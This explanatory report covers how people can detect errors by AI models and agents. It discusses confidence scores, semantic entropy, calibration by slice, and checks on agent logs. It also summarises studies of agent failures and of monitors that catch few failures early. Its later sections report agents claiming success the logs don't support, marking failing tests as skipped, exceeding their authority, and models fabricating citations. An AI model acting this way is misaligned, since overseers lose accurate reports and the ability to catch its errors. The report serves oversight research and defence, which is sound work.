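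This result shows how much participants relied on the tool, but not whether they relied on it for the right diagrams. Suppose one person sees five errors on easy diagrams and learns to bid 10 cents on easy ones and 40 on hard ones. Another sees five errors on hard diagrams and learns the opposite. With equal numbers of easy and hard diagrams, both bid 25 cents on average, so their averages don't differ even though both have learned where the tool fails.

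### Which patterns people can learn

Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how well a tool's strengths match what a user expected and how clearly the user can see those strengths. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people don't find it confusing. On this view, people can work with a tool whose errors are very unlike a human's if the pattern is easy to learn.

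Earlier research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019), which used simple yes-or-no advice such as whether a product is defective, supports the idea that people learn a model's errors best when the errors follow a simple rule every time. One possible reason is that people need only a few examples to notice such a pattern. Suppose the model gets every claim in a foreign currency wrong, but its general error rate is 3%. Three wrong summaries in a row would be very unlikely by chance, so a handler who sees three such claims can be fairly sure of the pattern.

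The effect of handwriting is much harder to notice, because the model gets 88% of handwritten claims right. If the handler checks 20 handwritten and 20 typed claims, there is an 8% chance that she finds no errors among the handwritten ones. There is a 17% chance that she finds no more errors among them than among the typed ones, in which case she could reasonably conclude that handwriting doesn't matter.

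Rules that combine several features are harder still to learn. Suppose the model fails only when a claim is both handwritten and in a foreign currency, and each feature independently occurs in one claim in ten. A handler who checks 50 claims a week would see such a case about once every two weeks. The handler would also have far more combinations than single features to consider, since ten features make 45 pairs. In Gans's model, too, learning where the AI is reliable is slow if tasks vary in many ways at once.

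### Descriptions and rules

An insurer that has measured its model's weak regions can tell its handlers about them. A new handler who reads in a note that the model gets 12% of handwritten claims wrong and 2% of typed ones learns at once what months of checking might not have taught her. But the note has to describe the right group. The handler who came to distrust all claims about boats would have done harm if she had written her conclusion down for her colleagues.

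A note that gives only the overall error rate is unlikely to be enough. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants saw a summary of the tool's results, including its error rate, before they bid, but their average bids differed by only 6 cents between a 10% and a 50% error rate. Anthis and colleagues suggest explicitly telling some participants about the pattern of errors, which would be a better test of such notes.

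Training can go beyond description and teach handlers a rule, such as "read the original whenever a claim is handwritten", so that they don't have to work out what to do themselves. They could practise on pairs of claims with the same content, one typed and one handwritten, and learn the correct answer after each. This would show them that the handwriting matters and keep them from blaming something else that handwritten claims often have in common, such as elderly customers.

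The rule would be fairly efficient, since she would find an error in about one in eight handwritten claims, compared with one in fifty typed ones. But she may come to regard typed claims as safe. Suppose that before the training she skimmed every summary and caught 120 errors, 40% of the total. Afterwards she catches all 120 errors in handwritten claims but stops skimming the typed ones. She still catches 120 errors, so the training has changed only which customers the missed errors affect.

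The insurer should therefore test a note or a training course on both kinds of claims. It could give the note to a random half of its handlers and ask all of them to estimate the chance of an error in each of 200 already-checked claims. The AUROC of those estimates would show whether the note had improved the handlers' mental models. The number of errors they caught in each kind of claim would show whether they acted on what they had learned. Asking them how much they trust the model would not measure either of these.

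### When an update moves the weak region

A developer may replace a model with one that is better on average but fails in different places. Suppose the handlers have learned to read every handwritten claim in the original and to rely on the model for typed ones. They catch the old model's 120 errors on handwritten claims and miss its 180 errors on typed ones. The new model makes the following errors.

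| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in handwritten claims (all caught) | 120 | 20 |
| Errors in typed claims (all missed) | 180 | 230 |
| All errors | 300 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97.5% |

The model has become more accurate, yet the handlers now let through 230 wrong summaries instead of 180. They also spend as much time as before on the handwritten claims, where they now find only 20 errors. In a second 2019 paper, on updates in human–AI teams, Bansal and colleagues describe a tradeoff between a model's performance and its compatibility with what its users have learned.

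People may also expect a new product to work like one they already know. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan holidays, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had experience with agents like these. They generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, but the agents' abilities often didn't match what participants expected. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this mismatch came from experience with chatbots.

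Before the insurer adopts the new model, it can run both versions on the same claims with known answers and list the claims that only the new one gets wrong. In the example there must be at least 50 among the typed claims, and there could be many more, because the new model may also have fixed some of the old errors. If the list has a pattern, the insurer can revise its note to the handlers on the day of the change. If it has none, the handlers should stop treating typed claims as safe and check a random sample of them until they know more. They should keep checking some handwritten claims too, because otherwise they won't notice if the model improves on them.

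## Confidence scores and disagreement between answers as signs of error

A handler who knows that the model misreads handwriting still has no reason to suspect any one of her 9,000 typed claims more than another. The model's behaviour on each claim can give her a reason. The scores in this section depend on that behaviour, unlike distance from known data, which depends only on the claim.

### Four signals and who can obtain them

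| Signal | What it measures | What the overseer needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model made its own words | Probabilities from the developer, or a model with public weights | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives when asked how sure it is | Only the ability to ask | A few more words of output |
| Agreement | How often repeated answers match | The ability to run the model again | A full run per answer, plus the comparison |
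| Internal probe | What the network's activations indicate about correctness | Access to the activations, and graded answers for training | Almost none after training |

An insurer that rents a commercial model can always get the model's stated confidence and check for agreement between its answers. The insurer gets token probabilities only if the developer releases them, and it normally can't see the activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

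A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. But the average can hide an error. Suppose a model writes a 60-token summary, giving 59 of the tokens a probability of 99% but the first digit of an amount only 55%. Converted back to a probability, the average is 98%, close to the 99% it would be if the model had given every token 99%. Someone checking the summary would learn more from the probability of that digit than from the average.

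Token probability also mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If a model would always give £7,200 as the amount the customer wants, but could phrase the answer in four equally likely ways, each phrasing has a probability of at most 25%.

A model's stated confidence avoids the problem of wording, but it is also generated text and need not match the token probabilities. In a mixed method called P(True), a tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token for "true". This method therefore also requires access to token probabilities.

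A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on graded answers to predict errors from the model's internal activations.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing repeated answers is easy when they are numbers or multiple-choice letters. For sentences, somebody has to decide which answers count as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this in three steps:

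1. Sample several answers to one question, with enough randomness for them to differ. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. A language model judges whether one answer implies another.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is −Σ (share of group) × ln(share of group).

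The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities. GPT-4 didn't provide these when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they also tested a discrete version that only counts answers. It worked about as well.

Suppose the insurer asks the model ten times how much a customer is claiming. Seven answers mean £7,200, two mean £1,200 and one means £7,700. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If all ten mean £7,200, there is one group and the entropy is 0. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of £7,200 would count as ten different answers and have the highest possible entropy, ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

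The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so every answer to it gets the same score. A summary that gives £7,200 and one that gives £7,700 both score 0.80, although seven of the ten answers support the first amount and only one supports the second. A handler judging a particular summary should also check what share of the answers agree with it.

The grouping can go wrong too. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely error. Whether a year and an exact date count as the same answer depends on what the user needs.

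Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. P(True) and entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning both had about 0.70, and a simple probe had 0.69. The probe did worse on question sets that differed from its training data, while semantic entropy needs no training. But these results come from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023, none of which was a reasoning model.

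### When every answer repeats the same mistake

The typed claim lists a repair cost and, lower down, a refund. If the model misses the refund every time, all ten answers give the same wrong amount and the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were right. More samples would repeat the error and make the wrong amount look more reliable.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their method to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The method doesn't help with errors a model learned from its training data or with systematic failures of reasoning.

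*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common repeated errors are. Four leading models of late 2025 each answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, then judged whether their two answers to each question were consistent. The first answer stood if the model judged them consistent, and otherwise the model abstained. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so they could be off by about a percentage point.

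| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had already declined to answer about a third of the questions before the check, so its remaining errors may have been mainly ones it makes consistently. Some errors may also have survived because the model wrongly judged two different answers to be consistent. Comparing more than two answers might catch more errors.

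### Asking a second model

A second model can catch a mistake that the first one always repeats, provided it doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose the insurer adds a model with the same error rates, 2% on typed claims and 12% on handwritten ones, and flags every claim on which the two disagree about the amount. Even if the models' errors are independent within each pile, both will be wrong on about 18 of the 10,000 claims, 4 typed and 14 handwritten. That is twice the 9 claims (0.03 × 0.03) expected if their errors were independent over the whole batch, because both models make more errors on handwriting.

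If the two models also give the same wrong amount on those 18 claims, disagreement flags 282 of the first model's 300 errors. It also flags 282 summaries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so half the flags mark an error by the first model.

The models could share far more errors than that. They may have learned from many of the same web pages, and both may misread an ambiguous 7 as a 1. If they share 200 errors, disagreement flags only 100 of the 300 errors, a hit rate of 33% instead of 94%. It also flags 100 correct summaries, so half the flags are still justified, and a handler who looks only at flagged claims would notice nothing wrong. To find out how many errors the models share, the insurer has to check some claims on which they agree.

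### Comparing the signals on reasoning models

Repeated answers cost more with reasoning models, since each one requires a whole new chain of reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence and agreement in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They also averaged the two:

combined score = ½ × share of answers that agree + ½ × average confidence stated in those answers

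The table gives AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones. The humanities group includes law and business.

| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two answers | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
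| Combined, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, eight answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence from two answers worked better than using either signal alone from eight. This is probably partly because two answers either match or don't, so agreement alone leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. If two summaries both state 90% confidence, the combined score is 0.95 when they match and 0.70 when they don't.

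Del and colleagues suggest that agreement between answers may be a weaker signal in reasoning models because one run already considers and discards several solutions. In a comparison with one of the models, agreement was a better signal when the model reasoned less.

Results differed widely from these averages in some subjects. In business, the AUROC of stated confidence from a single answer was 0.79. In law it was 0.57, little better than chance, and the combination of eight answers reached only 0.68. Reading an insurance policy is closer to law than to arithmetic, so the insurer shouldn't expect results to match the figures for mathematics.

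Commercial models also differ a good deal in how reliable their stated confidence is. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports results on benchmarks that include programming problems and questions about images. On three of these benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.90 and expected calibration errors from 0.04 to 0.06. Gemini 3.5 Flash had AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.88 and calibration errors from 0.11 to 0.14.

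A more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of 300 questions correctly than an open model with 32 billion parameters. But its stated confidence, measured at several points during each task, had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125).

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than random guessing with honest confidence. For example, on questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.19, while a model that is right 60% of the time and always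 states 100% scores 0.40.

A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without being better at finding errors. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in an eight-billion-parameter model that forecasts events. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. An overseer who only wants to know which forecasts to check first would gain almost nothing from the probe on data like these.

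Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised it for confident errors. Most of its remaining errors then came with low stated confidence, and its accuracy did not fall.

### Long answers

A single confidence score for a summary is hard to use because a summary contains many facts. If a model states 99% confidence in a summary of 20 facts, it might be well calibrated about each fact but badly overconfident about the whole summary. If the errors were independent, a summary whose facts were each 99% likely to be right would be entirely right only 82% of the time.

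Stated confidence can be even less reliable for long answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that when ordinary chat models gave long answers to scientific questions, their confidence scores were high almost regardless of whether they were right. Reasoning models did slightly better.

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. They split the text into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers scored each claim by the average entropy across its questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

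The method also shows the handler which fact is doubtful, but checking one summary with 20 facts and two questions for each would require 120 further answers. The insurer could reduce this to six by checking only the amount.

### Why training can produce confident guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the way developers test models encourages them to guess when they don't know the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". On those benchmarks, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. A model that has never come across someone's birthday therefore scores higher on average by guessing a date, with one chance in 365 of being right, than by saying it doesn't know.

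Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so models keep guessing even after later training. Kalai and colleagues give an example from OpenAI in which o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions because it answered almost all of them. More than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

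Their remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). The expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right should expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one with a 70% chance should expect to lose 0.2.

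This account also explains why token probabilities can become less informative. A base model that doesn't know a birthday may give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, which correctly indicates that whichever date it picks is almost certainly wrong. Later training can remove this warning by teaching the model to favour one date. GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

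### Replies to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that incentives change what a model does but don't connect its words to facts, and that the incentive account wrongly assumes a model can detect when it lacks a fact. Evidence from semantic entropy and probes counts against the strong form of this objection, because both methods find information about errors in the model's own behaviour or activations. The objection is more convincing for errors that a model repeats every time. If neither the model's answers nor its activations distinguish such an error from a fact, it has no basis for deciding when to abstain, even if abstaining is rewarded.

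Some argue that false statements are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can be right on all inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a system could avoid false statements by answering a fixed list of questions, using a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise saying "I don't know", though few people would find it useful. The two positions are compatible because the proof concerns models that answer every input rather than abstaining on some.

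A narrower objection is that changing benchmarks may not change training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts that current scoring rewards guessing, but points out that a reformed benchmark directly affects training only if developers also train models on it. The benchmark could still affect which model they choose to release.

The best way to test whether rewards affect guessing is to change the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this and found that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. This shows that rewards can reduce guessing, but not that they caused the guessing in existing models.

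Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for that cause in invented references. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from successive stages of training. The rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the trained models, but not in the three original base models. He had predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, but it wasn't. He acknowledges that the trained models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations.

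### Withholding the least confident answers

In selective answering, a system gives only the answers whose confidence is above some threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

Suppose the insurer ranks its 10,000 summaries by a confidence score. The 1,000 least confident contain 150 errors, the next 1,000 contain 60, the next 3,000 contain 60, and the 5,000 most confident contain 30. (This score has an AUROC of 0.81, similar to those of the better signals above.)

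| Coverage | Summaries released | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 150 | 1.7% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 90 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 30 | 0.6% |

Withholding the first 1,000 summaries removes half the errors, and withholding the next 1,000 removes a fifth. If the insurer withheld summaries at random, the risk would stay at 3% however many it withheld. A perfect confidence score would bring the risk to zero at 97% coverage. Because the model makes some errors confidently, the actual risk stays above zero even when the insurer withholds half the summaries.

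In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the consistency check reduced the share of questions GPT-5 answered from 93% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 47% to 25%. A user who assumed the remaining answers were correct would still have been misled by a quarter of them.

Which of two signals works better can depend on the share of questions answered. On the GPT-4 biographies, semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when at least 80% of the questions were answered, and P(True) was slightly better below that. The insurer should therefore compare signals at the share of questions it needs answered, not only by AUROC.

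A model told to answer only when it is at least 90% sure may not apply that threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested such instructions on twelve versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. How often the models abstained depended on whether the prompt explicitly offered that option, rather than on the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

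This wasn't only because they misjudged their own chances of being right. Moon also gave them the threshold and the probability that an answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four still scored below a model that never answers. The insurer would do better to collect a confidence score and apply the threshold itself.

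### Good calibration overall and bad calibration on handwriting

A confidence threshold applied outside the model works only if a given score corresponds to the same chance of being correct on new questions as on those used for calibration. Moon calibrated P(True) on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included many obscure subjects. A threshold of 75% did worse there than giving the model the option to abstain.

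The same problem can occur within a single batch. Suppose the claims model states 95% confidence for 2,000 summaries.

| | Typed | Handwritten | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with 95% confidence | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Right | 1,746 | 154 | 1,900 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 77% | 95% |

Over all 2,000 summaries, the average confidence exactly matches the accuracy. For handwritten claims, though, it is 18 points too high. Slight underconfidence on typed claims cancels this out in the overall average because there are nine times as many of them. If the insurer releases every summary with a confidence of 95% or more, nearly one in four of the handwritten claims in that group will go out with a wrong summary.

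An overall calibration error can't reveal the overconfidence on handwritten claims, whatever bins the insurer chooses, because both kinds of claim have the same stated confidence. The insurer has to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each kind of claim, as ConfidenceBench does for different types of question. Even a fairly small sample would expose the overconfidence, since with 200 handwritten claims the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 71% to 82%.

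The insurer can then correct the scores separately for each slice, so that 95% on a handwritten claim becomes 77%. This moves the claim below typed ones with a confidence of 90%, so the handler would read it sooner. A single correction for all claims would leave their order unchanged and would not help her choose which to read. But to correct the scores for a slice, the insurer needs claims from that slice that it has already checked.

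## Signs of error in an answer and in an agent's record of work

A handler can also look for signs of error without running the model again, by reading the summary closely and comparing it with the claim. How much this helps depends on which signs she pays attention to. One way to study this is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s to describe how people judge something they can't observe directly. For example, a walker judging how far away a hill is relies on cues such as haze and the apparent size of the trees. The lens model treats these cues as a lens through which she judges the distance.

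Each cue, or sign, has a validity, which is how closely it tracks the truth, and a use, which is how much it influences the person's judgment. Brunswik measured both as correlations. For a sign that is either present or absent, differences are simpler:

validity = P(wrong | sign) − P(wrong | no sign)

use = P(suspected | sign) − P(suspected | no sign)

Clumsy wording has a validity of 0 as a sign of error if clumsy and fluent summaries are wrong equally often. Its use is still 30 points if a handler rereads 40% of the clumsy summaries and 10% of the others. The flag for amounts that differ from the cover form has a validity of 29 points, because 30% of flagged summaries are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. Its use is 0 if the handler finds it annoying and ignores it.

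Researchers who built on Brunswik's work derived an equation for how well a person's judgments match the truth. If she has no information beyond the signs, it reduces to

r = G × R_e × R_s

Here r is the correlation between her judgments and the truth. R_e is the correlation between the truth and the best prediction from a weighted sum of the signs. R_s measures how consistently she follows her own weighting of the signs, and G measures how closely her weighting matches the best one. With R_e at 0.6, R_s at 0.8 and G at 0.5, r is 0.24. Training that corrected her weighting completely would raise G to 1 and r to 0.48. r can't exceed 0.6 however well she uses these signs, so she would need better signs to go higher.

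Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer is. They add that the overseer also needs an effective way to intervene.

### Signs in an answer

The table lists six signs that a worker can check for in an answer, with an innocent explanation for each.

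| Sign | Check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | Search for the title and author, then open the source | A misspelt title or a page that has moved |
| A figure that is not in the source document | Search the document for every number in the answer | The model correctly added or converted figures |
| A contradiction | Compare every amount, date and name that occurs more than once | Two different things, such as the date of the damage and the date of the claim |
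| A broken rule of the field | Test the answer against rules that should always hold, such as that items add up to the total | An exception that the worker doesn't know |
| An implausible value | Compare it with past cases of the same kind | An unusual case |
| A reply to a different question | Write down in one line what the answer tells you, and compare that with the request | An ambiguous request |

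If two statements really contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If a source is invented, the reference is wrong, but the statement it was meant to support may still be true. Invented references are worth looking for whenever an answer cites anything, because the trained open models in Naboulsi's study fabricated references at a rate of 57%. Finding that a source exists is only mildly reassuring, because the source may not support the statement.

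Each sign catches only certain errors. If the model misreads £7,200 as £1,200, a search of the claim for 1,200 will probably find nothing, which exposes the error. If the model reports the repair cost and overlooks the refund, the search will find its figure in the claim and miss the error. The search is also least useful on handwritten claims, where the model errs most. A program can't search handwriting directly, and if it searches the model's transcription, it will find the misread number there. None of the six checks reliably catches an omission, such as a missing date. To catch omissions, the handler needs a list of what every summary must contain.

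An implausible value is a weaker sign of error than it seems. Suppose 1% of correct summaries and 20% of wrong ones contain an amount outside the usual range. Among the insurer's 10,000 claims, 300 of which have wrong summaries, 97 correct summaries and 60 wrong ones would contain such an amount. Only 38% of the summaries with unusual amounts would therefore be wrong, and the other 240 wrong summaries would contain amounts that look normal.

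In Del and colleagues' results, contradictions between two answers to the same question predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.71, depending on the subject. How well the other signs work depends heavily on the documents, so the insurer should test them on its own documents. It could check 300 wrong summaries and 300 correct ones for figures that are not in the claim. If it finds such figures in 90 of the wrong summaries and 6 of the correct ones, the hit rate is 30% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. At the usual error rate of 3%, the precision is then 32%.

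### What researchers have found in failed runs

An agent leaves a record of its work, often called a log or trace. It shows the commands the agent ran, their results and the messages the agent wrote. Researchers have used such records, and people's complaints, to classify how agents fail.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which several agents work together. Six experts read 150 records and developed MAST, a list of 14 types of failure. A language model then labelled most of a collection of 1,642 records from seven systems. In a test against human labels, the model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of its own labels matched theirs.

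Of the failures in the collection, 44.2% were system design problems, such as repeating steps or disobeying the task's specification. Another 32.3% were misalignments between agents. In one example, an agent that controlled a phone app didn't pass on to its supervisor that the username had to be a phone number, so the supervisor kept trying to log in with an email address. The remaining 23.5% were verification problems, in which an agent stopped too early or checks were missing, incomplete or wrong.

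Some of these failures have simple remedies. In a simulated software company, one agent could end a discussion without the agreement of the agent that played the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Which failures occur also depends on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private information. It also finds failures that MAST doesn't include, such as one agent never discovering what another can do.

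Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, took the user's point of view. They searched 163,487 posts on the discussion site Reddit for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, and found 6,623. They left out cases where the agent simply wasn't able to do the task. Their taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups:

| Group | Share of reported failures |
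|---|---|
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping too early | 29.0% |
| Departing from instructions or from the plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresenting actions, tools, sources or the state of the files | 17.3% |
| Exceeding its authority, or asking permission needlessly | 15.7% |
| Overconfidence, flattery and similar social failures | 6.8% |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% |
| Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

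These shares show what people complain about, which is a poor guide to what they experience. Mittal and colleagues described failures from the list to 73 experienced users, and the share who had experienced a category was almost unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). Over-positivity, for example, made up only 1.3% of the reports, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

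The users also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious they considered a failure, the harder they thought it would be to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they were judging descriptions, so the result doesn't show how often people miss these failures. But it suggests that users' reports of their own experience may leave out failures they didn't notice. For example, only 4 of 17 users said an agent had ever passed a check without achieving the check's purpose, but this kind of failure looks like success, so some of the other 13 may have missed it.

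In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined records of 1,794 runs in which agents carried out tasks through a computer's command line. The agents were built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, the researchers looked for the decisive error, meaning the one that in hindsight determined the failure.

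In 58% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. One agent tried to move into a software project's folder before building a website there. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder, and nothing in the record looked wrong until another command failed 21 steps after the mistake.

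### Signs in an agent's record

Suppose the insurer asks an agent to update the addresses of 400 customers, and the agent reports that it has finished. A clerk could check the report by counting the updates in the log. If there are only 386, the report is wrong about at least 14 customers. The table lists this check and four others. The shares of labelled failures come from Cemri and colleagues, the shares of reported failures from Mittal and colleagues, and the share of failed runs from Zhao and colleagues.

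| Sign | Check | How common the problem was |
|---|---|---|
| A claim of completion that the log doesn't support | Find the action behind each claim, and open the result | Fabricated success in 26% of failed runs |
| A skipped or altered check | Compare the list of tests before and after the run, and read their results | Missing or incomplete checks were 8.2% of labelled failures |
| Repeated identical actions | Count repeats that gave the same result | 15.7% of labelled failures |
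| Actions outside the assignment | Compare what the agent changed or contacted with a list written beforehand | 7.5% of reported failures |
| Unexplained changes | Compare copies from before and after, and look for the reason for each difference | Departures from the expected course were 11.5% of reported failures |

The clerk should use evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the customer database. One of the users in Mittal and colleagues' study now reads every change to their files before accepting it, rather than trusting the agent's summary. Another person found that an agent had reported updating 15 files when one of them lacked the working change. A user also wrote that an agent asked to make failing tests pass had instead marked them to be skipped. A clerk who looked only at the number of failed tests would not have noticed the problem.

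Reading the whole log is rarely practical. The novice users whom Shome and colleagues observed struggled with the amount that agents communicated, even on tasks that took at most 20 minutes. A program can do much of the checking in the table, which is mostly counting and comparing. But the insurer has to write the list of permitted actions before the run starts, because almost any action can seem reasonable afterwards.

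The percentages in the table show how common these problems were, but how reliably a sign indicates failure also depends on how often it occurs in successful runs. For example, an agent waiting for a bank transfer may sensibly check the account 30 times and get the same result each time.

Zhao and colleagues compared failed and successful runs. A visible error signal, such as an error message, appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones, so seeing one is almost no help in predicting whether a run failed. An inexperienced overseer might well give it a lot of weight. Agents in successful runs also made mistakes, and in 71% of those runs they recovered from at least one.

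The agent's response to errors was more informative. Before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Treating the lack of any response as a sign of failure would therefore catch 63% of failed runs and wrongly flag 8% of successful ones. These figures probably overstate how well the sign works. Recovery never becomes impossible in a successful run, so the agent had the whole run in which to respond. The people who labelled the records could also see how each run ended, which could have biased their labels. Still, an overseer who finds an error message in a log would do better to look at the agent's next few actions than to count the messages.

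The number of steps an agent spends on a repair may also help people notice a failure. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones 12. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these attempts made up 39% of all wasted steps. Each repair could look reasonable on its own, so an overseer would have to question the agent's diagnosis to see what was wrong.

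### Predicting failure before the agent finishes

An overseer who could tell early that a run was going wrong could stop it before it did damage, but overseers had little time to do this in the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, were beyond recovery by about step 12, and showed the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps.

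To test whether a monitor could do better, the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read only the first part of a record and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. When it judged that a run was, it was right 82% of the time. But it identified only 18% of the runs that were beyond recovery when given the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before recovery became impossible.

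The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share of these cases caught from 3% to 22%. An overseer should therefore keep the original instructions with the log. The 82% comes from a test with equal numbers of failed and successful runs. If only one run in ten were beyond recovery and the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, about 56% of its alarms would be correct.

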